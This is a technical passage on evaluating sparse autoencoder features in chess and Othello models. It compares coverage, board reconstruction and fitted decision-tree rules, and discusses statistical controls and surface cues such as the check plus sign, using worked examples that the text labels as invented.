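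| Fitted rule | For each feature, search for board facts that predict when it fires | each feature has a short description, even if it isn't on the evaluator's list of concepts |

### Looking for a single feature

The strictest rule accepts a feature only if its precision and recall are both high. It suits a dictionary with separate features for concepts such as "white knight on f3" and "white knight on g5". The early Othello experiment that found 9 and later 33 matches was a search for such features, although it used AUROC to find them. The drawback of the rule is that it only counts matches, so with a cut-off of 0.9, a concept whose best feature has a recall of 0.89 adds nothing to the count, the same as a concept with no feature.

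Coverage also looks for one feature per concept, but it gives partial credit. Karvonen and colleagues compute it in four steps:

1. Take one concept, such as "white knight on f3".
2. Turn every feature into a yes/no detector, at each of several thresholds, and compute its F1 for that concept.
3. Keep the highest F1 and ignore all other features.
4. Repeat for the remaining concepts and average the results.

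This procedure allows one feature to be the best match for several concepts. A feature that fires only in the opening could be the best match for "has a queen", "has castling rights" and "has both bishops", and all three scores would enter the average. Karvonen and colleagues describe coverage as a measure of monosemanticity, or having a single meaning. An evaluator who uses it that way should also count how many different features are best matches.

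Coverage drops when an SAE divides a concept among several features. Suppose a concept is true in 400 positions, and four features each fire on a different 100 of them and nowhere else. Each feature has a precision of 1.00, a recall of 0.25 and an F1 of 0.40, so coverage for this concept is 0.40. If k features with perfect precision split a concept equally, the best F1 is 2/(k + 1), which is 0.67 for two features and 0.18 for ten. If the split is unequal and the largest share is a fraction s of the concept's positions, the best F1 is 2s/(1 + s).

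Such divisions are a known side effect of training for sparsity. Bussmann, Nabeshima and colleagues (2025) describe three forms in *Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders*. In feature splitting, which Lin and colleagues blamed for their low recalls, narrow features replace a general one. In feature absorption, the general feature remains but fails to activate in some cases where its concept applies. In feature composition, one feature stands for a combination such as "red triangle", and there may be no feature for "red" or "triangle" alone. A sparsity penalty favors combined features because one active feature replaces two.

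Absorption and composition affect the scores differently. Suppose knight forks are 20% of all forks, and a general fork feature stops firing on them because a specialised feature has taken them over. If the general feature is otherwise perfect, it has a recall of 0.80 and an F1 of 0.89. Absorption on this scale lowers recall only a little, but composition can lower it much more. Suppose White has a pawn on e4 in 3,000 positions, a knight on f3 in 2,500, and both in 1,000. A feature that fires exactly when both are present has perfect precision for each piece, but its F1 is only 0.50 for the pawn and 0.57 for the knight.

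Bussmann and colleagues observed absorption in SAEs of different sizes trained on a small model of children's stories. In a dictionary with 300 features, one feature fired on words such as "she" and "girl" and on female names, including "Lily". With 1,000 features, the corresponding feature no longer fired on "Lily", because a separate "Lily" feature did. Their remedy, the Matryoshka SAE, trains several nested dictionaries together. The smallest has to reconstruct the activations on its own, which favors general features.

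They argue that these distortions get worse as dictionaries grow, which would lower coverage. Karvonen and colleagues found the opposite for chess and Othello, where SAEs with 8,192 features did better on coverage and board reconstruction than SAEs with 4,096. The two sizes scored almost the same on the usual measures of sparsity and reconstruction quality. A comparison of only two sizes doesn't refute the argument. The smaller dictionaries may have had too few features to represent some concepts, and this could have mattered more than any extra splitting in the larger ones.

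### Pooling every precise feature

Board reconstruction drops the requirement that a single feature capture a concept by itself. Karvonen and colleagues assume that when an interpretable feature fires, a particular concept is usually present, even if the feature fires rarely. The procedure has two stages, each with its own set of 1,000 games.

1. On the first set, list for each feature all the concepts for which its precision is at least 0.95.
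2. At each position in the second set, see which features fire, and predict that every concept on their lists is true and all others are false.
3. Compare the predicted board with the real one and compute F1 for that position.
4. Average over positions.

A feature's list of matching concepts may be empty or contain several. In an example from Karvonen and colleagues' slides, one feature is precise for a white pawn on b6, another for no concept, and a third for both a black queen on d5 and a white pawn on d4. Blank squares don't count towards the score, so a position where no listed feature fires gets zero. For chess, the researchers also leave out pieces that are still on their starting squares, because the move number alone makes those fairly easy to predict.

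The four features that share a concept all qualify, and together they fire on all 400 positions, so reconstruction for that concept is 1.00, while coverage is 0.40. The feature for a pawn on e4 and a knight on f3 also qualifies, and it helps reconstruct both squares. Reconstruction is the more useful score for reading the position from the features, while coverage is more useful for finding a single feature to monitor or edit.

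There is evidence that real concepts are spread out this way. In the fifth of the six layers of his 6 × 6 Othello model, Zhang found nine transcoder features whose fitted rules concerned the same square. He set all nine to zero at a point in one game when the opponent had a disc on that square. The probability of a move that would be legal only without that disc rose from 0.02% to 7.37%. Setting three of the nine to zero raised it to 5.55%, and a control with an unrelated feature left it at 0.02%. Under coverage, only one of the nine features would have been matched to this square.

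### The two scores on the chess model

Karvonen and colleagues report both scores for each concept, along with the F1 of a linear probe trained on the same layer.

| Concept | Coverage | Board reconstruction | Linear probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Piece on a given square | 0.41 | 0.67 | 0.98 |
| Square threatened by the opponent | 0.71 | 0.93 | 0.96 |
| Has castling rights | 0.82 | 0.98 | 1.00 |
| Can capture the queen | 0.48 | 0.62 | 0.66 |
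| Is in check | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Has both bishops | 0.86 | 0.83 | 1.00 |
| Can give check | 0.54 | 0.27 | 0.93 |
| Has ambiguous moves | 0.57 | 0.25 | 0.72 |
| Has a fork | 0.38 | 0.13 | 0.68 |
| Pin on the board | 0.33 | 0.20 | 0.67 |

For pieces and threatened squares, reconstruction is much higher than coverage. Karvonen and colleagues attribute the gap for pieces to the many features that are precise for a configuration of several pieces. These features have low recall for each piece but are useful when pooled.

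The order is reversed for "can give check", forks and pins. For "can give check", their explanation is that few features reach a precision of 0.95, while at least one less precise feature has an F1 of 0.54. The numbers fit this account. A feature with an F1 of 0.54 and a precision of at least 0.95 would have a recall of about 0.37, and pooling it with others could only raise recall. If the pooled precision stayed at 0.95, a reconstruction score of 0.27 would mean a recall of only about 0.16. For pins and forks, the corresponding recalls are 0.11 and 0.07. (These recalls are inferences, not published results.)

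The inferred recalls also assume that the researchers pooled all positions before computing F1 for a single concept. Averaging F1 position by position, as their formula does for whole boards, wouldn't work. When nobody is in check and no check feature fires, there are no true positives, false positives or false negatives, so F1 is undefined. Counting such positions as 0 would make a score of 1.00 for check impossible, while counting them as 1 would give rare concepts high scores even if the dictionary never detected them.

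Probe scores help separate two possible causes of a low reconstruction score. For "can give check", the probe reaches 0.93, so the model's activations contain the information in a simple form, and the dictionary has failed to put it into precise features. For forks and pins, the probe scores below 0.70. It scores below 0.95 on six of Karvonen and colleagues' fifteen groups of concepts, which they take as a sign that the model doesn't represent those six linearly. The model might represent them in some other way or not at all. A low reconstruction score for pins may therefore be weak evidence about the SAE.

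The probe for "can capture the queen" is also weak, at 0.66, but here the pooled features reach 0.62, so the dictionary seems to have captured most of what is linearly available. Check has a perfect score in every column, possibly because the transcript marks each check with a plus sign. Kutasov and Steinberg found that almost none of the good check features activate when the sign is missing.

Each column of the table gives the best score that any SAE reached, so the coverage and reconstruction scores in a row may come from different SAEs. The gap between them is therefore only a rough guide to how a particular SAE stores a concept.

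The paper also reports inconsistent scores for pieces on squares. Its main results table gives a best coverage of 0.48 instead of 0.41, and a best reconstruction of 0.85 instead of 0.67. Karvonen and colleagues don't explain the difference. A change in which squares they scored probably isn't the reason, because the linear probe has an F1 of 0.98 in both tables. That score excludes blank squares and starting squares, and including them would raise it to 0.99. The random-weight model's scores also match across the two tables.

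A different selection of trained SAEs is a more likely explanation. The repository *chess saes* holds several sweeps, or batches of SAEs trained with different settings. The file listed for the random-weight model has "standard" in its title, while the file for the trained model does not. The detailed table may cover only standard SAEs, for a fair comparison with the random-weight ones, or it may come from an earlier sweep. This is a guess from file names. Reconstruction exceeds coverage in both tables, so the qualitative result is the same. However, a later study that beats 0.67 hasn't necessarily beaten the best of these SAEs.

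### How pooling can go wrong

Board reconstruction excludes features with a precision below 0.95, so a small difference in precision can change the score abruptly. Suppose ten features each cover a different tenth of a concept with a precision of 0.94. Together, they would have a recall of 1.00, a precision of 0.94 and an F1 of 0.97. But none qualifies, so the reconstruction score is 0. Karvonen and colleagues themselves warn that other ways of recovering the board from the features could give qualitatively different results.

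Features that qualify individually can still perform poorly when combined. Suppose a concept is true in 500 positions, and 20 features all fire on those 500. Each feature also fires on 26 positions where the concept is false, with no overlap between features.

| Invented detector | Correct firings | False alarms | Precision | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any one feature | 500 | 26 | 0.95 | 0.97 |
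| All 20 features pooled | 500 | 520 | 0.49 | 0.66 |

Each feature adds new false alarms, but they all fire correctly on the same 500 positions. If the 20 features had instead covered 20 different groups of 500 positions, the correct firings would have added up too, and the pooled precision would still be 0.95. Pooling is therefore risky when features duplicate one another rather than dividing a concept between them.

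Zhang mentions a feature for a nearly full board, with all four corners and three edges occupied, that has 29 duplicates in the same transcoder. In the first layer of his SAEs, 617 features yielded only 312 distinct rules. Pooling duplicates lowers precision only if their false alarms differ, so the number of duplicates alone doesn't show how much precision is lost.

An evaluator can avoid the problem by building the pool one feature at a time on the training games. As with a lower cut-off, extra firings raise F1 only if the fraction that are correct exceeds half the current F1. In the example, the second feature adds 26 new firings, all of them wrong, so the evaluator leaves it out and the pool is a single feature with an F1 of 0.97. Reporting the pooled precision and recall separately would also help, because a low reconstruction score can mean either that precise features are missing or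 that their false alarms have accumulated. For forks and pins, readers can't tell which happened from the published F1 scores alone.

A pool that fires whenever any member fires also can't combine evidence from several members. Suppose White can give check in 35% of positions, and two hypothetical features each have a precision of 0.80 for this concept, so neither qualifies. The odds that White can give check are 0.35/0.65, or 0.54, before either feature fires. A precision of 0.80 means odds of 4, so one firing multiplies the odds by about 7.4. If the features fire independently of each other, both in positions with the concept and in those without it, then both firing raises the odds to about 30, which is a precision of 0.97.

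A linear probe can use such combinations because it adds up weighted contributions from the whole activation vector. This may partly explain why the probe reaches 0.93 for "can give check" and the pooled features only 0.27. A rule that accepted pairs of features could narrow the gap, but 8,192 features form about 33.5 million pairs, so many would look precise by chance.

### Pooling cells on the Othello board

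Cao and colleagues apply both measures to their 192 Othello square states. For reconstruction, they replace Karvonen and colleagues' formula with a single F1 pooled over all cells, where a cell is one state of one square at one position.

Pooling gives more weight to crowded boards. Suppose a dictionary finds all 20 pieces in one position and one of four in another, with no false alarms. The F1 scores are 1.00 and 0.40, averaging 0.70. Pooling the two positions gives 21 of 24 pieces found and an F1 of 0.93. In Othello, a position after 50 moves has 54 discs and one after 10 moves has 14, so the later position counts for nearly four times as much in the pooled score.

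Cao and colleagues mask the 64 blank-square states. Scoring them too would raise the average base rate from about 27% for discs alone to one third over all 192 states, because exactly one of the three states (mine, theirs or blank) is true of every square. Predicting that every state is true would then give a pooled F1 of 0.50 instead of 0.42. Every position would also have exactly 64 true cells, so late positions would no longer carry extra weight.

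If blank squares counted, features that carry hardly any information about the board would also qualify. No disc can reach the edge in the first three moves of a game. A feature that fires only during those moves therefore has a precision of 1.00 for "blank" on all 28 edge squares, and would contribute 28 correct predictions every time it fired.

The masking caps Cao and colleagues' coverage values at 0.667. They left the values uncorrected to keep them comparable with those of Karvonen and colleagues, so the earlier Othello scores probably have the same cap. If so, the published best coverage of 0.52 corresponds to an average best F1 of 0.78 for the disc concepts. The random-weight score of 0.27 becomes 0.41, which is about what an always-on detector would get, so those SAEs may contain features that fire almost everywhere. The linear probe's coverage of 0.99 is above the cap, so the researchers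 must have computed it differently. These conversions are inferences and need checking against the code.

Reconstruction also varies widely between SAEs with similar numbers of active features. In the main comparison by Cao and colleagues, the eight SAEs have between 184 and 260 active features per position, but their reconstruction scores range from 0.464 to 0.938.

### Fitting a rule to each feature

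To compute coverage and reconstruction, researchers start from a list of concepts and look for features that match them. Zhang instead starts from a feature and looks for board facts that predict when it fires. Lin and colleagues wrote rules by hand to predict when features fire in Leela Chess Zero, while Zhang has a program fit a decision tree, which is a branching series of yes/no questions. The questions come from about 700 facts about the game, including who holds each square, which discs the last move flipped, the most recent moves and the number of legal moves.

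A feature counts as firing when its raw value exceeds its learned JumpReLU threshold. Zhang takes a balanced sample of positions where the feature fires and where it doesn't, with at least three of each, and fits decision trees up to ten levels deep. He keeps the shallowest tree that reaches an F1 of 0.99 on validation data, or the best one if none does.

The fitted rules can be quite unlike the concepts on a list of pieces and squares. One first-layer feature fires as long as neither of two particular opening moves has been played, and its tree has an F1 of 1.00. A second-layer feature fires near the end of the game, when there are at least 28 discs on the board and fewer than three legal moves (F1 0.96). A list of pieces and squares would contain no good match for either feature. A fifth-layer feature does fit such a list, because its rule is that the opponent holds a certain square (F1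 0.96).

Zhang reports how many features in each layer have a tree with an F1 above a given threshold. The percentages of features above 0.90 in the next table come from his counts.

| Layer | Transcoder features with F1 above 0.99 | Above 0.90 | SAE features with F1 above 0.99 | Above 0.90 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 58.1% | 84.9% | 35.8% | 50.2% |
| Second | 16.7% | 75.7% | 28.2% | 61.1% |
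| Third | 10.4% | 67.5% | 20.7% | 63.8% |
| Fourth | 4.9% | 48.7% | 15.4% | 63.5% |
| Fifth | 4.1% | 57.6% | 10.2% | 59.1% |
| Sixth | 1.8% | 70.8% | 6.8% | 43.3% |

Zhang concludes that early layers contain simple features and later layers more complex ones. With an F1 cut-off of 0.99, the share of features that pass falls steeply throughout. With a cut-off of 0.90, the transcoder share falls until the fourth layer and then recovers, while the SAE share rises before it falls. Zhang notes that most of the last layer's transcoder features above 0.90 need deep trees that people can't really understand. A high F1 doesn't guarantee a short description, because a tree with ten levels can have up to 1,024 end points.

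The percentages also depend on the number of features in each layer. Zhang analysed 617 SAE features in the first layer and 4,108 in the last. The number with an F1 above 0.99 rose from 221 to 280, but the share fell from 35.8% to 6.8%. For transcoders, both the number and the share fell.

The share of features with a good rule depends on the size of the dictionary, while coverage averages over concepts. If a dictionary of 8,192 features has one perfect detector for each of 768 concepts and nobody can explain the other features, its coverage is 1.00 but only 9% of its features have a good rule. Conversely, if all of a dictionary's features track which moves have been played, every feature could have a perfect tree while coverage of the board is poor.

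A tree can also fail because the 700 facts don't include the relevant one. To test for this, Zhang compared single trees with random forests, which combine the votes of 100 trees and can fit more complicated rules. A single tree reached an F1 above 0.90 for about 70% of the features, and for most of these the forest did too. For 13% of transcoder features and 20% of SAE features, neither method reached 0.90. Zhang attributes these failures to missing facts rather than to the limits of a single tree. That is plausible, but a feature that mixes unrelated conditions could also make both methods fail.

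The tree predicts whether the feature fires, so "fires" is the rare class and the feature's firing rate determines the class imbalance. In Zhang's transcoders, dividing the average number of active features by the number of features in use gives an average firing rate of about 2.5% in the first layer and 7.2% in the last. The base rate of a concept such as "the opponent holds this square" doesn't affect this imbalance, but it does affect how well the concept can predict when the feature fires.

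Sampling equal numbers of positions where the feature does and doesn't fire removes this imbalance but inflates recall and therefore F1, as in the earlier check example. Suppose the opponent holds a certain square in 40,000 of 100,000 positions, and a feature fires on 2,000 of those and nowhere else. F1 is 0.10 in the full set. A balanced sample has 500 positions where the feature fires and 500 where it doesn't. The opponent holds the square in all of the first 500 and in about 194 of the others, so F1 rises to 0.84. Fitting a tree would still involve searching for a narrower rule, but finding one would improve the score by less than in the full set.

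A high F1 on a balanced sample can hide many positions where the rule holds but the feature is silent. Suppose a rule holds on 99% of the positions where a feature fires and on 1% of those where it is silent. In a balanced sample, its F1 is 0.99. At the natural firing rate of 2.5%, false positives and false negatives are no longer equally common, and F1 falls to 0.83. At a firing rate of 7.2%, it is 0.93. If Zhang's validation samples are balanced like his training samples, as his description suggests, some features just above 0.99 would score considerably lower on whole games. Rules with no errors would keep their perfect score. Publishing each feature's firing rate next to its F1 would let readers correct for this.

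## Ruling out chance matches and surface cues

A feature can satisfy any of these matching rules by chance, or because it tracks something that usually accompanies the concept, such as the move number or a character in the transcript. Scoring more games reduces chance matches but not matches from surface cues, because the cue and the concept occur together in the extra games too.

### How many firings a precision needs

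Suppose a feature fires on ten positions and the concept is true in all ten. The measured precision is 1.00, but a feature with a true precision of 0.74 would have a 5% chance of firing correctly all ten times (0.74¹⁰ ≈ 0.05). The result therefore only rules out a true precision below 0.74, at the 95% confidence level. When all n firings are correct, this one-sided lower bound is 0.05^(1/n), which first reaches 0.95 at n = 59.

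| Correct firings | Measured precision | 95% lower bound on true precision |
|---|---|---|
| 10 of 10 | 1.00 | 0.74 |
| 19 of 20 | 0.95 | 0.78 |
| 95 of 100 | 0.95 | 0.90 |
| 59 of 59 | 1.00 | 0.95 |
| 92 of 93 | 0.99 | 0.95 |
| 300 of 300 | 1.00 | 0.99 |

One false alarm raises the number of firings needed for a bound of 0.95 from 59 to 93, and a second raises it to 124.

Cao and colleagues require only ten firings before they label a feature with a concept. With exactly ten firings, a feature with a true precision of 0.80 gets the label 11% of the time, and one with a true precision of 0.90 gets it 35% of the time. Ten firings are therefore weak evidence for a claim about one particular feature, but they are acceptable for rebuilding whole boards, where a bad label produces false alarms that lower the final score.

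Testing on more positions is easy, because a program supplies the labels and there are millions of recorded games. A feature that fires on 1 position in 10,000 will fire about 59 times in 590,000 positions, which is roughly 15,000 games at 40 positions each. The same bounds apply to recall, with the number of positions where the concept is true in place of the number of firings.

### Positions from the same game

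These bounds assume that each firing is independent evidence. Firings in a board game rarely are, because a black pawn that reaches h3 may stay there for twenty moves, and a feature that fires on one of those positions will probably fire on most of the others.

Suppose a feature fires 60 times and is always right, but the firings come from six games, with ten consecutive positions in each. If all 60 firings were independent, the lower bound on the feature's precision would be 0.95. If the ten firings within a game are always right or wrong together, there are only six independent successes, and the bound is 0.61. The appropriate bound is probably in between. An evaluator should therefore report both the number of firings and the number of different games they came from.

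The bootstrap is the usual way to get an interval for a feature that makes some mistakes. The evaluator draws 1,000 games at random from the 1,000 available, allowing repeats, recomputes the score, and does this a thousand times or more. The interval is the range covered by the middle 95% of those scores. The evaluator draws whole games because positions from the same game are related, and drawing positions singly would treat them as independent. In an invented example, a feature fires ten times in each of 30 games, always correctly in 27 of them and always incorrectly in the other three, so its precision is 0.90. Resampling positions gives an interval of about 0.87 to 0.93, while resampling games gives roughly 0.8 to 1.0.

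Cao and colleagues resample source games for most of their intervals. This understates the uncertainty for the features that look best, because a feature with no errors in the original sample has none in any resample. Its interval runs from 1.00 to 1.00 even if it fired only ten times. The exact bound in the table is the right one for these features, with games counted instead of positions if the firings are clustered.

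Two different games can share their first dozen positions because human players repeat the same openings. Kenneth Li and colleagues, who trained the Othello model, note in *Emergent World Representations* (2022) that cutting branches out of the game tree doesn't guarantee new boards at test time, since different orders of moves can lead to the same board. Removing exact duplicate positions is a simple precaution, but it lowers the share of opening positions and so changes the base rates.

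### The best of thousands

When an evaluator searches a dictionary for the feature that best matches a concept, the top score tends to be partly luck because the search covers so many candidates. An SAE with 4,096 features, each tested at ten thresholds, gives 40,960 candidate detectors per concept, and 500 such SAEs give more than 20 million. Many of these detectors are nearly identical, so the effective number is smaller but still large.

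Common concepts are the easiest to match by accident. "Has a queen" is true in 87% of positions, the base rate inferred earlier, so a feature that fires on ten random, independent positions is right on all ten with probability 0.87¹⁰, or 0.25. If all 4,096 features in a dictionary fired this way, about 1,000 of them would have a measured precision of 1.00. Raising the minimum to 59 firings would leave about one feature that is right every time, but about 50 would still reach a precision of 0.95, which allows two errors in 59.

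For a concept with a base rate of 27%, such as a disc of a given colour on a given Othello square, ten lucky firings have a probability of only about 2 in a million. A dictionary of 4,096 features and a list of 128 such concepts make 524,288 pairs, so one accidental match would be expected in total. But this again depends on independence. If each feature's ten firings came from two games, and the disc stayed in place throughout both runs, the probability would be 0.27², or 7%, and the expected number of accidental matches would be about 38,000. (That is a worst case, since discs in Othello change colour often.)

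Selection also inflates the scores of features that have some connection with the concept. Suppose 50 hypothetical features never fire falsely, and each has a true recall of 0.30, for a true F1 of 0.46. If the sample contains 20 independent positions with the concept, the highest-scoring feature will typically catch 11 of them, for an F1 of 0.71. With 2,000 such positions, the best score would be about 0.49. The bias nearly disappears, even though the search still covers 50 features, because each score is measured more accurately.

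### Separate games for choosing and scoring

As with thresholds, the remedy is to score the winner on new games. In the invented example, its F1 there would average about 0.46.

Karvonen and colleagues describe such a split only for board reconstruction, and Karvonen's post, *Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders with Board Game Models*, doesn't mention one for coverage either. If the evaluation used a single set, the published coverage scores are somewhat too high.

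The size of the bias depends on how common the concept is. At 40 positions per game, 1,000 games contain 40,000 positions. A concept with a base rate of 5% appears in about 2,000 of them, so the bias should be small. A pawn on an unusual square, with a base rate of 0.05%, appears in about 20, and these might come from only two or three games. A best F1 of 0.71 for such a square could be due in large part to chance.

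Reconstruction also has this problem to some extent. According to the post, the researchers computed F1 on the test games at every threshold and reported the maximum, and the published figures are also the best of all the SAEs. A stricter design would use three sets of games, one to choose features and thresholds, one to choose the SAE, and one to produce the published number. The correction would probably be small for an average over hundreds of concepts, but it might not be for a single strategic concept with few cases.

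### Shuffled labels

Held-out games show how well the chosen feature does, but not how high a score the search would have produced if no feature were related to the concept. To find out, an evaluator can break the link between labels and positions, then repeat the whole search, including the choice of threshold and SAE. Comparing the chosen feature with a single random feature would be too lenient, because the chosen feature was selected for having the best score among many.

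There are two useful ways to shuffle. The first deals the labels out at random over all positions. This preserves the base rate and nothing else, and it makes luck look rarer than it is, because it scatters runs of consecutive positions that had the same label. The second gives each game the complete label sequence of another game, so that the label at move 12 of one game becomes the label at move 12 of the other. The runs survive, and so does any connection between the concept and the move number. For "has castling rights", a feature that fires in the opening will score well under the second shuffle and much less well under the first. The second shuffle therefore sets a higher and more relevant bar. (It works only among games of similar length.)

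If none of 199 shuffles scores as high as the real labels, the estimated probability of getting such a score by chance is at most 1 in 200. With 768 concepts, about four would pass this test even if the dictionary had learned nothing about any of them, so testing many concepts requires more shuffles and a stricter cut-off. Karvonen and colleagues report that evaluating one SAE takes under five minutes. At that rate, 199 shuffles take less than 17 hours for one SAE but nearly a year for 500, unless the evaluator stores and reuses the activations. Picking the SAE on separate games first and shuffling labels only for that one takes less computation.

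In a related control, Cao and colleagues tested what their illegal-move detectors would score by chance. They tried to separate one legal move from another in the same game, so the two groups should not have differed. Their linear probe had an AUROC of 0.49 (interval 0.46 to 0.51), and the SAE-based versions scored between 0.485 and 0.508. These results justify using 0.5 as the chance level. A systematic difference between the two groups of games, such as in move number, would have moved the scores away from 0.5.

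### Random weights

The third control is to run the same search on SAEs trained on the random-weight model. Their scores can't come from anything the model learned about the game.

This comparison is fair only if both searches cover the same number of SAEs, because the best of 500 is more likely to score high by chance than the best of 50. Both sets of chess SAEs are public in *chess saes*, so anyone can rerun the control with equal numbers.

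The control can also lead researchers to underestimate what a model represents. In *Emergent World Representations*, linear probes that classified squares as black, white or empty had error rates above 20% on the trained Othello model, only slightly better than on a random-weight model. The researchers inferred that any board representation in the model did not have a simple linear form.

Neel Nanda, Andrew Lee and Martin Wattenberg then changed the labels. In *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* (2023), they trained linear probes to classify each square as "mine", "yours" or "empty" from the point of view of the player to move. On 1,000 held-out games, these probes were highly accurate by the fourth layer. The baselines again included a random-weight model. The trained model represented the board linearly, but the earlier labels did not match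 that representation. When a concept scores barely above the random-weight control, the evaluator should therefore consider whether the rule is written in the wrong terms before concluding that the model lacks the concept.

Another easy comparison is to score the trained model's own neurons in the same way as SAE features. Karvonen did this after submitting the paper. According to *Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders with Board Game Models*, the Othello model's neurons did surprisingly well, although the SAEs were better at reconstruction. A feature's match to a concept is weaker evidence for the SAE if a neuron matches the concept equally well.

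### Pieces that have not moved

Every chess game starts from the same position, so knowing that a transcript has reached move 3 is enough to place most of the pieces. An SAE feature that tracks the place in the transcript, such as one that fires at the full stop of move 3, therefore has very high precision for "white king on e1" and for many other pieces on their original squares.

Karvonen and colleagues measured how much pieces on their starting squares add to the board reconstruction score. They scored an SAE trained after the first layer of the chess model, where linear probes find very little information about the board. The score was 0.52 with those pieces included and 0.01 without them. Nearly all of the 0.52 came from information about how far the game had gone, which is why the researchers leave these pieces out.

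Masking discards real information about the board, since a rook still on h1 matters for castling. It also removes only the crudest form of the cue. White's knight usually reaches f3 within the first few moves, and a white king that has castled usually stands on g1 by the middle of the game. The move number partly predicts both positions, even though neither piece is on its starting square.

A better baseline than the always-on detector is therefore a detector that uses only the move number. In an invented example, a concept is true in 95% of positions up to move 10 and in 20% of positions from move 11 to move 40. Firing on every position gives an F1 of 0.56, while firing only on positions up to move 10 gives 0.75. A feature with an F1 of 0.75 for this concept may be responding only to the move number.

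Openings are harder to rule out. Karvonen's post gives the example of feature 172 in one SAE. When this feature is active at all, there is a 98% chance of a white knight on f3 and a 79% chance of a black bishop on g4. Above half of the feature's maximum activation, the chance for the bishop rises to 98%. A reader asked whether the feature might represent a chess opening instead of the pieces. Precision can't settle this, because in most games the feature would fire in the same positions either way. An evaluator can test the difference on positions where the players chose the opening but the knight has since left f3, and on positions where the knight and bishop reached the same squares from a different opening. A sample of 1,000 games may contain few such positions, but the evaluator can search a larger file.

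### The missing plus sign

Chess notation marks a check with a plus sign, as in "Nd4+". The sign is redundant, because the moves already determine whether the king is under attack. In ordinary transcripts, "White is in check" and "Black's last move ends in a plus sign" are true at the same full stops, so a feature that detects one perfectly also detects the other perfectly. Testing on new games, shuffling the labels or using a larger sample can't show which of the two the feature detects.

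Kutasov and Steinberg edited the text to test whether the 30 supposedly perfect check features responded to check itself or to the plus sign that marks it. They deleted the plus sign, so that "Nd4+ 26." became "Nd4 26.", and recorded the features at the full stop as before. The features almost never fired, so recall fell to nearly zero even though the board positions were the same.

| | Plus sign in the transcript | No plus sign |
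|---|---|---|
| White is in check | Ordinary games: the features fire | Edited transcripts: they almost never fire |
| White is not in check | Not reported | Ordinary games: the features are silent |

The perfect score comes from ordinary games, which contain only two of the four combinations of plus sign and check: both present or both absent. The experiment added check without the sign and showed that the features depend on the plus sign, or on something that depends on it. They probably detect more than the character itself, because some of them respond to the direction from which a rook or queen attacks the king, which the sign doesn't indicate. Testing the fourth combination, a false plus sign in a position without check, would help. If the features still fired, they would be responding to the notation. If they didn't, they would require both the sign and a real attack on the king.

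The random-weight control did not reveal any of this. The trained model beat the random-weight model most clearly on check, although both had the plus sign in their input. The trained model had evidently learned to carry the sign forward to the full stop, and the control excludes only cues that are available without learning.

The result does not establish what the model represents about the position. When Kutasov and Steinberg cut transcripts off just before a plus sign, the model predicted the sign about 97% of the time, so at that point it can detect that the move gives check. After they removed the sign, the probability of a legal move fell from about 100% to 60%. Kutasov and Steinberg argue that a model that did not detect the check would score below 60%, since most moves do not get a king out of check. That seems right, but they give no figure for such a model. One could estimate it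 by taking the moves that would be legal if there were no check and counting how many of them happen to answer it.

If the model still encodes some information about the check, that information must lie outside the 30 features, perhaps in features that scored lower or in a part of the activations that the SAE fails to reconstruct. Testing a linear probe for check on the edited transcripts would show whether the information is still linearly decodable.

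The features may still represent check, but as the model estimates it rather than as the rules define it. In the games the model was trained on, a move without a plus sign did not give check, so deleting the sign is strong evidence that the king is safe. A feature that represents the model's estimate should then stop activating. The drop in legal moves fits this reading, because the model would rarely ignore a check it had detected.

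Several other concepts don't always match their cues, even in unedited games. A player who castles, which the transcript records as "0-0", can't castle again, but a player also loses the right to castle by moving the king in the ordinary way. Scoring a castling-rights feature only on games in which White lost the right without castling would show whether the feature depends on the notation. For "has a queen", the equivalent test uses games with an early exchange of queens.

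### Controls for a rare concept

Pins show how several controls can work together on a concept that is harder than check and has no symbol in the notation. *Linear Pin Representations and the Limits of Patching Evidence*, presented at the machine learning conference ICML in 2026, examines a chess transformer with 270 million parameters that plays without search. It is limited to absolute pins, meaning pins to the king. The researchers trained a linear probe to detect them and found that it did well above three baselines:

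- A probe on the bitboard, a direct encoding of which piece stands on which square, shows how much of the concept can be read off the raw board by adding up pieces.
- A probe on the untrained model shows what the architecture provides before any learning.
- A probe trained on random labels shows how much a probe can achieve by fitting noise.

None of the controls described so far does the job of the first baseline, which matters because this model takes the board as its input. A pin depends on a line of squares with exactly one piece between the attacker and the king, and a weighted sum over single squares captures this poorly. A probe that clearly beats the bitboard baseline is therefore using something the network has computed.

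All three baselines concern a probe. A probe's success shows that the information is linearly present, but not that any SAE feature represents pins. In the chess model of Karvonen and colleagues, the best feature for pins scored half as high as the probe. The baselines would also need to be adapted for features. Instead of using a bitboard probe, an evaluator could treat each of the 768 piece-on-square labels as a feature and record the best F1 any of them reaches for the concept. A supposed castling-rights feature, for example, should score higher than the label "white king on e1".

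The researchers also shifted the model's activations along the pin direction, which often changed its evaluation of positions but rarely its recommended move. They then did the same with a direction for the closest broader concept, a king standing in line with an enemy bishop, rook or queen, whether or not there is a pin. This placebo direction was nearly at right angles to the pin direction, yet a shift of equal size had a larger effect on the evaluation.

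*Fork Around and Find Out Part 3* describes a similar surprise in Maia-3, another chess transformer. Its authors had interpreted one attention head, a component that moves information between parts of the input, as a detector of knight forks. They made probes to test that idea and found that the head mostly suppresses pointless knight moves.

For an SAE feature, near misses can serve the same purpose and are easy to collect. A program can find positions in which a bishop, rook or queen is in line with the enemy king but two pieces stand between them, so that neither is pinned. These positions are a small part of any ordinary sample, so a feature that fires on all of them may lose little precision on that sample. Reporting the feature's false-positive rate on these positions separately shows whether it distinguishes a pin from mere alignment.

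## A worked example in which the matching feature changes with the method

En passant is a pawn capture that is legal for only one move. When a pawn advances two squares and lands beside an enemy pawn, the enemy pawn may capture it on the next turn as if it had advanced only one. Suppose an evaluator takes 100,000 chess positions with White to move, and White has a legal en passant capture in 1,000 of them, a base rate of 1%. The evaluator wants to know which feature of an SAE stands for this concept. (Every count in this example is invented.)

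There are three candidates. Feature A fires in most positions where en passant is legal, but also fires weakly in many where it isn't. Feature B fires for one subtype, captures by a white pawn in the d or e column, which make up 400 of the 1,000 cases. Feature C fires whenever Black has just moved a pawn two squares. This is true of 10,000 positions, and in 9,000 of them White can't capture the pawn en passant.

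| Feature and threshold (t, as a share of the maximum) | Correct firings | False alarms | Firing rate | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, t = 0 | 900 | 2,100 | 3.0% | 0.30 | 0.90 | 0.45 |
| A, t = 0.2 | 800 | 200 | 1.0% | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.80 |
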